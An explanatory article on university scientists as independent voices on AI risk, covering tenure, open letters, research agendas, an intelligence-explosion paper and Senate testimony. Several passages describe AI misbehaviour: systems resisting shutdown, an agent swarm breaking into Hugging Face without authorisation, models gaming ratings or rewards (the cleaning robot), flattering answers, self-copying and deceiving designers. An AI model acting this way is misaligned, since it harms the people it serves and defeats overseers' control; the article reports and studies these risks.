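# Academic researchers as independent expert voices on AI risk

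## What makes a university scientist an independent expert on AI risk

University scientists regularly testify before legislatures about artificial intelligence (AI), sign public warnings, write scientific assessments for governments and sit on official advisory bodies. Politicians and journalists usually present them as independent experts, meaning that they understand the technology and have no stake in the companies that build it. Hardly anyone doubts their understanding, at least of how the models work. Their independence is harder to establish because it involves several conditions, and a scientist can meet one while failing another.

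Seven of these scientists come up repeatedly. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded the research institute Mila and, in 2025, LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Geoffrey Hinton is professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own start-up. He, Bengio and Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the creation of ImageNet, the image collection on which deep learning first proved effective, and also runs a company, World Labs. Melanie Mitchell of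 the Santa Fe Institute studies how AI systems reason and doubts that they understand as much as their test scores suggest. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is known for debunking inflated claims about AI.

University scientists do not share a single position on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton, Russell and Narayanan as senior advisers, although Narayanan is far less alarmed than the other two.

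### Frontier AI and the risks in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, producing images and operating a computer. It gains these abilities through training rather than explicit programming. Its makers pass huge quantities of data through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The makers understand the resulting model poorly. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few organisations can pay that, and most of those that do are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which policy documents call developers.

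One worry is misuse, in which people deliberately use a model to cause harm. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that a system for designing medicines could also design a bioweapon, and that changing its goal from good to bad takes little more than new instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

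Other harms are already occurring and require no bad intent. Bengio's examples were a loan algorithm biased against people of colour because its training data were biased, and a vision system that recognises Black faces less well. There is disagreement over how much attention such present harms should get relative to future ones. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on risks at the frontier.

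Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and control cannot easily be regained. Bengio compared the mechanism to a contract when he explained it to the senators. No contract can foresee every case, so a party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and nobody yet knows how to specify an AI system's goals without similar gaps. A system that pursues a badly specified goal may also work out that it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off, and resist. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without authorisation. OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, so the episode does not meet the full definition of loss of control, but it casts some doubt on the February judgement.

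Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes how bad the outcome would be, not its cause, which might be either misuse or loss of control. It is the most disputed AI risk. In an interview that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* summarised in October 2026, Hinton compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. He added that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, so the 10% is not a measurement.

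Bengio and colleagues call the evidence for these risks robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity, but for capabilities that do not exist yet it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. A legislator can check a claim about fraud against cases, but for a claim about loss of control in 2030 she has to rely much more on the judgement of the person making it, so that person's motives matter more.

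### Why governments look outside the developers

AI developers know the most about their own models, but Bengio and colleagues note that companies have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that competition can push them to put speed ahead of risk management. Hinton was harsher in the October interview, asking whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets.

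Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first. A company that profits from delay is poorly placed to advise on that choice. Outside scientists, however, often have to rely on what developers choose to disclose. The International AI Safety Report addressed this by sending a draft to industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, while its writers kept the final say over the text.

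### Four senses of independence

Advisers are financially independent when nobody with an interest in their advice pays them. A university salary provides some of this independence, but companies and private donors fund a good deal of academic AI research, and professors can consult, hold shares or found firms, as Li and LeCun have. Public funding also creates dependence. Bengio's institute, LawZero, won CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The institute therefore doesn't have to rely on AI developers for that money, but Bengio has a reason to stay on good terms with governments he advises.

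A scientist's independence from an employer depends on whether the employer can punish them for speaking. Universities, unlike companies, offer tenure, a permanent appointment that the university can end only on narrow grounds. The usual American reference is the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, which the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges agreed on. Under its terms, professors may research and publish freely, and the university should not censor or discipline them when they speak as citizens. After a probation of at most seven years, the university may dismiss them only for adequate cause, with a hearing, or in a genuine financial emergency. The two associations later endorsed the principle that an opinion voiced as a citizen is not a ground for dismissal unless it clearly shows the professor is unfit for the post.

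These protections have limits. Junior researchers on probation should have the same freedom, but they can lose their posts when probation ends. Research for financial gain requires an understanding with the university. The main limit is that tenure protects professors only from their university, so a company can still stop a grant, end a consulting contract or refuse access to its models. Tenure also doesn't require professors to be impartial. The AAUP asks them to be accurate, show restraint and make clear that they do not speak for their institution, but a tenured professor with a large shareholding can do all of that. The AAUP statement is also an American professional norm, and Bengio and Hinton work in Canada.

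When a state commissions scientific advice, it matters whether the scientists are free from government instruction. Governments chose the subject of the International AI Safety Report, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, helped to run the report's secretariat. Over 30 countries and international organisations also nominated members of its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the report's content, including its conclusions.

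Independence from prior commitment to a cause is the hardest condition to verify, and disclosure forms do not cover it. A scientist who takes no company money and is free from direction by an employer or government may still have settled on an answer before looking at the latest evidence. Years of public warnings or public scepticism can lead a scientist to do this.

### Hinton's departure from Google

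Hinton makes the clearest claim that leaving a company frees an expert to speak. According to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he had been a vice president and engineering fellow at Google from 2013. He also held a professorial title at Toronto during that time. In May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google. The *New York Times* had implied that he wanted to criticise the company, and he corrected this on Twitter. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he left because he wanted to be free to discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He added that the company had acted very responsibly.

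On this account, Google had not gagged him. He described a subtler and probably more common constraint, in which an employee considers how his words will affect his employer before speaking. Other accounts suggest that his motives for leaving were more mixed. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management that spring, reported that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025), a Greek account of an interview with the *Financial Times*, reports him as saying that his departure had less to do with fear of punishment than with retirement and a new freedom to talk openly about the risks.

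The versions are compatible, but the later one weakens the story of a scientist who gave up his post to warn the world. Hinton was also unusually well placed to leave, since he was at retirement age and his reputation was secure. His case is good evidence that a company salary restrains what people say about AI, but it is no evidence that what they say after leaving is correct.

### Four roles for scientists

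A scientist who is free to speak still has to decide what kind of advice to give. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an online series about his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke describes four roles, which follow from one's views of democracy and of the place of science in society. According to a review in American Scientist, Pielke contrasts a view of democracy in which scientists use their knowledge to serve competing interests with one in which they lay out the options for whoever decides. The book's opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to eat.

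The pure scientist would talk about nutrition in general and leave the visitor to decide. Pielke doubts that anyone really fits this role, since funders expect research to be useful. The young Bengio came close. He told the Senate that he took up neural networks in the 1980s out of curiosity about the nature of intelligence.

The science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which restaurant is nearest, but offers no opinion on which is best. Expert committees usually work this way, and the Swiss website naturalsciences.ch gives the country's Covid-19 task force as an example. The International AI Safety Report's chapters on what general-purpose models can do and what risks they pose fill this role in AI.

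In Pielke's restaurant analogy, the issue advocate recommends one restaurant, which in politics means arguing for one policy. Hinton did this in 2026 when he called for an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to show the regulator, before release, that a model does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue that letting companies release a product and suing them afterwards is the wrong order. Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy.

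An honest broker presents the full range of choices, as a guide to all the restaurants does for a visitor. The nearest AI example is the last chapter of the International AI Safety Report, which describes testing practices, technical safeguards and ways to make society more resilient, but recommends no specific policy. The example is imperfect because the chapter deals more with methods of managing risk than with laws a parliament might pass.

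Pielke's main target is a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. In the closing chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) blamed this habit for turning science into a proxy for politics. He also thinks that arbitration and honest brokering are very hard for one person and best left to committees. Bengio illustrates the difficulty, because he chairs an assessment that makes no policy recommendations but also wants an international agreement on AI. When he argued for one in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), on the day the report came out, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair. That openness means he is not a stealth advocate in Pielke's sense, though readers may not keep his two roles apart.

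Some scholars think the honest broker is an illusion. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), argues for an idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom instead. Lindblom thought that all analysis serves somebody's interests, so experts should admit whose interests they serve and then help solve the common problem. If he is right, nobody can be wholly free of prior commitments, so it is more useful to ask advisers to be candid about theirs.

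### The channels of advice

Scientists reach governments through five main channels, which differ in what goes in and what comes out.

| Channel | What goes in | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testimony | A committee's invitation and one scientist's own view | A statement on the public record, and answers to legislators |
| Open letter | A short text by a few drafters | A warning or demand with a list of signatures |
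| Consensus document | Discussion among the experts who will put their names to it | The claims that all of them can accept |
| Scientific assessment | A mandate from governments, published research, rounds of review | A long survey of the evidence and its gaps |
| Advisory body | Members whom a government appoints, and its questions | Advice that the government is free to ignore |

Testimony is quick and personal. In July 2023 Bengio could tell the senators what worried him and, in the same document, ask for faster regulation, more safety research and publicly supervised laboratories to prepare defences against rogue AI, without needing a reviewer's agreement. An assessment takes longer because it involves many more people. The 2026 report, published in February, drew on evidence from before December 2025. Its writers had already published an interim update in October 2025 because they thought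 the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

Signatures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since two people can sign the same sentence for different reasons. A consensus document requires more of its signatories and tends to claim less, because any one of them can refuse to accept a phrase. An advisory body's independence depends on how its members are appointed, because a government that chooses them shapes the advice even if it never gives them instructions. Bengio has also served on an advisory body, the Canadian government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

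Some appearances fit none of the rows. In September 2026 Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators, led by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). Two months later he joined EU heads of government in Dublin for the part of an informal meeting that dealt with AI's safety and social effects, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (NTV, 2026). On such occasions the host chooses the expert, and the scientist speaks to politicians directly rather than through a committee.

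## Open letters and consensus documents led by academics

AI scientists sign two kinds of joint document. In a warning, they tell governments, companies or the public about a danger and usually ask for action. In a research agenda, they list the research that scientists should do and funders should pay for. The warnings are far better known. Academics gave them much of their authority, but non-profit organisations, not universities, drafted the three most famous.

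### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on developers to take a six-month pause from training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

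Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at launch, including Elon Musk's and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that over 1,500 professors and over 1,800 chief executives had signed. Its *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810 signatures, of which those 1,500 professors would make up just under 5%, though more may have signed later. Other counts exceed 50,000. Pranksters added false names before the official launch and FLI tightened its checks afterwards, which may explain part of the difference between the counts.

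The developers did not heed the letter's call to pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) notes. FLI pointed to other effects, such as UNESCO's appeal that same week for governments to adopt its AI ethics framework, but FLI was assessing its own letter.

FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA experiments after halting some of them. The comparison is limited because the biologists could halt their own experiments, whereas most of the professors who signed FLI's letter were not training the kind of model it covered. FLI itself noted that only a very small pool of organisations could train a model beyond GPT-4.

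### What the signatories meant

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing for a course at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of those who answered had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

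Some signatories disagreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand was probably more typical. He had weighed the letter and found that on average it matched his views.

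They signed the letter because of the effects it might have. Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, wanted to draw the attention of regulators, who he said would make a difference when a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious. Others wanted the public to notice. The only belief they all shared was that AI development was moving too fast.

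The survey is small, no journal reviewed it, and about three quarters of the people contacted did not contribute. But Struckman and Kupiec had the interviewees approve how the paper presented them, so the quotations are reliable even if the proportions are not. They show that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence that the signatory accepted its reasoning, and better evidence that they wanted AI development to slow down. A list of signatories also cannot show what the field as a whole thinks, which takes a representative survey. In 2024, professors signed letters both for and against California's AI safety bill SB 1047.

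### Twenty-two words on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a much shorter text. It was a single sentence of 22 words, stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the introduction was more than twice as long. In the introduction, the Center explained that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many of them shared that concern.

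The statement's brevity brought in people who had not signed the pause letter in March, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign and that the Center verified signatories by email or personal contact. Of the first 100 signatories listed in the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, 52 hold a post at a university or research academy, and about a quarter work for companies that develop AI. The Center put famous names near the top, so the proportions may differ further down.

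Such a broad group could sign the sentence because it omits almost everything they disagree about. It doesn't specify a mechanism, so a signatory may fear engineered viruses, loss of control or both. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can sign alongside someone who puts it at one in two. It also proposes no remedy, which is presumably why Altman could sign it while his company trained its next model.

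Others then read more into the statement than it said. The headline of the Center's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", though the signatories had made no such claim about its size. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, groups both 2023 texts as the "Pause letters", although the second does not call for a pause, and records critics' complaints that they served the companies and neglected present harms. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament. It suited a speech but proposed no measures for a government to carry out.

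The pause letter was longer than the extinction statement but gathered many more signatures, because anyone could sign it online. The extinction statement, though, had the support of people who opposed one another on policy.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another FLI page shows 134,015. These two counts probably date from different times, and neither separates academics from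 other signatories.

Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, along with Prince Harry, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. FLI's press release lists no chief executive of a leading developer among the notable names, although three had signed the May 2023 statement. Such executives were evidently deterred by a demand that would stop their companies' work.

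The 30-word statement still left room for disagreement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, FLI's press release, quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. The same release quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A safety requirement lets work continue once a developer meets it, while a prohibition stops the work first. FLI also defines superintelligence inconsistently. The press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, but FLI's introduction to the statement says essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release's definition would forbid much more.

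If governments adopted the first condition, it would also give scientists an unusual power, because the prohibition would last until they broadly agreed to lift it. The text does not specify who counts as a scientist or how broad the agreement must be. No government has adopted the condition.

### Research agendas before the Singapore meeting

Research agendas avoid some of these ambiguities because scientists can agree that a problem deserves study without agreeing how dangerous it is. FLI organised an early example in January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico: an open letter calling for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and LeCun signed it, though LeCun signed none of the later warnings.

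The letter came with a paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the technical work into four problems.

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, for instance by proving that a program meets its specification.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. Russell's textbook has a cleaning robot that earns credit for each piece of dirt it picks up, so it can tip the dirt out and pick it up again.
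- Security concerns outsiders who try to manipulate the system.
- Control is about correcting a system after it turns out to be wrong.

The paper also covered economics, law and ethics, including unemployment and liability for self-driving cars. Musk soon gave FLI $10 million, and by July 2015 it had awarded grants to 37 research teams. The pause letter had many more signatories, but its effects are all harder to trace than these grants.

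Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days at a time to agree on a text in person. Participants have included Bengio and Russell, as well as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they named red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance, helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out autonomous cyberattacks and deceiving its own designers. These texts contain policy demands, so they are partly warnings. They are particularly valuable as evidence that scientists from rival countries can accept the same wording, although the organisers choose whom to invite.

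Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also argued that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable. They listed problems too, including the tendency of models to give answers that please people instead of true ones. The paper's specific policy proposals make it harder to misread than the extinction statement, but they also exclude people who share the concern and disagree with the proposals.

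### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, omits most policy and goes into more technical detail. It came out of a meeting that the Singapore government hosted on 26 April 2025, timed to coincide with a large machine-learning conference in the city. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including university scientists and staff from AI developers and government AI safety institutes. A planning committee that included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, had prepared a draft based on the first International AI Safety Report, which the organisers revised in response to participants' comments on the draft.

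The document groups research problems by the stage at which a safeguard would act. This follows the principle of defence in depth, which is to use several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

The first group of problems concerns building trustworthy systems, including how to specify what a system should do. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and a model can learn to get good ratings without being honest or useful. Researchers therefore need better ways to turn what people want into a training signal, and a way to handle people who want different things.

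The next research area is risk assessment, which needs testing methods that put a dependable upper limit on what a model can do. A test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability doesn't prove that the ability is absent, since better instructions or extra software tools might reveal it. Without such a limit, a government that sets a legal threshold for dangerous capabilities cannot tell whether a model is below it.

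Control after deployment covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. An example is scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too fast or too difficult for a person to check each step. One approach uses other AI systems as checkers, which raises the question of how far to trust them.

Staff of competing companies could agree to this list partly because it concentrates on research that would benefit all of them. The document compares them to aircraft manufacturers, who compete for sales but share safety information. The agreement shows less than the word "consensus" might suggest, since a participant who wants to prohibit superintelligence and one who is trying to build it can both want better tests.

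### The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published a warning as long as a research paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines what happens as AI systems take over AI research and development (R&D). It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that would pack years of AI progress into months or less.

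Unlike the short statements, the paper describes a mechanism. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and these add to the workforce again. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to compare how much progress extra research labour brings with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The loop speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below.

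Their calculation uses estimates of r from a study of three areas of AI research, where the central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At the average estimate of r, each further doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the present pace would take about five weeks.

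The calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research and that neither computing power nor data runs short. In two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1, so the data do not rule out the opposite result. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates come from years when computing power grew rapidly, which may have made r look too high. They give no overall probability of an intelligence explosion, but argue that it is plausible enough, and the stakes high enough, for governments to prepare.

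They set three priorities for governments: visibility into how far companies have automated their research, ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparation for its effects. They propose specific measures more tentatively, introducing most with "should consider". These include compulsory reporting, independent auditors inside companies, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the means to pause particular work in data centres. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, omits "consider" and refers to a speed limit. Press coverage simplified the argument further. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote on launch day that such systems "will" create an intelligence explosion, then added that the researchers think this is far from certain.

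Thirteen of the 22 authors list a university affiliation. At least nine, including Hinton, Bengio, Song and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, and seven co-wrote the *Science* paper. Because of this overlap, the three documents do not show three separate groups of experts reaching the same view. It is too early to tell whether governments will act on the 22-author paper.

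### When company scientists sign

In May 2023, company leaders signed a one-sentence warning. In 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, put their names to a full argument with policy options that would bind their own employers. Their support makes the 2026 warning more credible in one respect, because people with a financial interest in fast progress have more reason to play down its dangers than to exaggerate them.

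They also have information that outsiders cannot see. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data they need exists only inside the companies. Their main evidence includes Anthropic's report that AI systems accounted for more than four fifths of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The figure may well be right, but Anthropic supplied it, and Clark, one of the company's founders, co-wrote the report and then helped to draw conclusions from the figure. The university scientists on the author list therefore do not provide an independent check.

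The two groups overlap. Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Song lists only Berkeley, so someone relying on the author list would take her for an academic with no company post, but Stan (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *The window for action may close* that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research.

Regulation can also benefit established companies if smaller rivals find compliance harder to afford. The paper acknowledges the related danger that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

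The industry co-authors have some say over the work they warn about, so they are closer to the biologists of 1975 than the professors who signed the pause letter were. But according to Stan, all the authors wrote in a personal capacity, and the paper contains no promise by Pachocki, Clark or their companies to slow down.

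## University scientists before the US Congress

A scientist who testifies before a committee of the US Congress has to answer legislators' questions, usually in public and sometimes under oath, whereas someone who signs an open letter doesn't have to explain why. However, the committee chooses which scientists testify.

### Invitations, statements and disclosure

Witnesses need an invitation to testify before a Senate committee. *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the process. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to represent a range of views, but they may choose witnesses who all hold the same one. The minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day, though it rarely invokes this right because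 the parties usually agree on the list informally. The House gives its minority a similar right, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a House committee alone decides whether testimony is relevant.

Professors have no reserved place on these witness lists. For a September 2025 hearing on the future of AI, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) lists the president of a trade association, the chief economist of a think tank, and a senior fellow at another think tank as the minority's witness.

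Senate witnesses normally file a written statement at least a day before the hearing. Committees seldom limit its length, so a scientist can present evidence in detail. At the hearing, the witness gives a short summary, often five minutes long, and senators then take turns asking questions. They may send more questions afterwards, which the witness answers in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026), committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing within 21 business days. Most committees rarely require witnesses to take an oath when the subject is legislation.

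The House also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose some of their interests. They must supply a CV and list any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that relate to the subject and date from the past 36 months (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported that the House had just added fiduciary roles, meaning positions with a duty to act in an organisation's interests. On Ramzanali's *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), filed for an Energy and Commerce hearing, the term covers advisers as well as directors and officers. A professor would therefore have to declare an advisory role at an AI developer, but not shares in the company or research grants from it, even if their laboratory depends on those grants.

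Witnesses can also leave out their institution's funding by stating that they represent only themselves. Responsible Statecraft found that since 2021, all eight House Foreign Affairs witnesses from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had done so. This exemption suits professors, who are expected under academic norms to make clear that they do not speak for their universities.

The Senate had no disclosure rule for outside witnesses when The New Republic looked into it, and neither of the Senate guides from May 2026 mentions one. Senators who want to know about a witness's interests have to ask. Joseph Sandler, a lawyer who specialises in foreign lobbying, told the Investigative Reporting Workshop that disclosure matters even if money did not shape an expert's views, because Congress assumes the advice is neutral.

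### Gary Marcus and Sam Altman in May 2023

On 16 May 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first prominent Senate hearing on the new chatbots. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who had sold an AI start-up to Uber.

Marcus was less concerned about extinction than about systems that produce convincing falsehoods and that outsiders cannot inspect. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, with independent scientists given access to the models at that stage. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models. The two were closer on regulation than might be expected of a professor and a chief executive, but only Marcus gave independent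 scientists a central role.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

Two months later the same subcommittee invited Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to move from general principles to enforceable laws. All three witnesses had signed the extinction statement in May (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). The senators therefore heard from nobody who thought the danger was exaggerated or who opposed regulation.

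Bengio wrote that he had once expected human-level AI to take a few decades to a century, but now thought it might take a few years to a couple of decades. He worried most about the short end of that range, because governments would probably need more than five years to prepare. He wrote that Hinton and LeCun had changed their minds in the same way, though of the three only Hinton thought that researchers probably already had all the necessary ingredients.

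Russell did not say when human-level AI would arrive. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce it, and he listed breakthroughs still needed, such as a consistent internal model of the world and long-term planning. He noted that language models could not deliberate before answering and still got long additions wrong. Developers have since overcome much of this by training models to reason at length before answering. Russell had warned against relying on such limits. In September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

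The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, records that Blumenthal understood the witnesses to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it could take a few years or a couple of decades. Scientists can correct a politician's interpretation during a hearing, but the signatories of the extinction statement had no such chance when politicians quoted it.

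Russell began his discussion of control with the problem that Bengio compared to loopholes in a contract. Russell called it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Social media algorithms, for instance, were designed to maximise clicks and learned to manipulate users. He thought language models were even harder to judge. They learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell or to win office, so a model may pick up those goals without anyone being able to detect them.

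He offered this as a possibility, but he had firmer evidence that high scores can mislead. His research group had shown that an average player, using an unusual but legal style, could beat Go programs rated far above the human champion.

Bengio told Senator Blumenthal that the right regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100. He referred to his own calculations, but his written testimony contains none, and no senator asked to see them.

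### What the three witnesses wanted

| | Bengio | Russell | Amodei |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | Licences, independent audits, and registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power | Licences, registration, and proof of safety from the company | Safety tests, some by outside testers and government experts |
| After release | Monitoring of advanced systems | Removal from the market after unacceptable behaviour | A way to recall models if the tests were wrong |
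| New agency | Yes, a single one | Yes | A new or an existing one, provided it acts fast |
| Safety research | As much money as goes into making AI more capable | Public funding, plus the threat of recall to make companies pay | Public funding for ways to measure danger |

Bengio organised his proposals around four things that governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI systems, how well their goals match human values, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He also wanted a worldwide treaty and a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. He argued that the laboratories working on defences against rogue AI should be in several countries, so that the other laboratories could continue if one country's government stopped being democratic.

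Some of his proposals would have restricted his own profession. He asked for ethics boards to review AI research at universities, as they do in medicine, and for an end to public releases of the largest models, although he had supported open-source software throughout his career. This makes it hard to dismiss his testimony as a bid for academic influence, even though he also asked for a great deal of research money.

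Russell proposed removing systems from the market because no agency could fund safety research on the scale of the industry's investment. He told the senators that companies pursuing human-level AI were attracting about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. (His written testimony gives a lower figure, $20 billion in the first three months of 2023.) Under his proposal, a company whose model helped terrorists or broke into other computers would have to withdraw it until the company could show that this would never happen again. That would give the company a strong reason to pay for the safety research itself. Russell argued that providers must prove their products safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. He added that food safety experts had told him there were far more rules about sandwiches than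 about AI.

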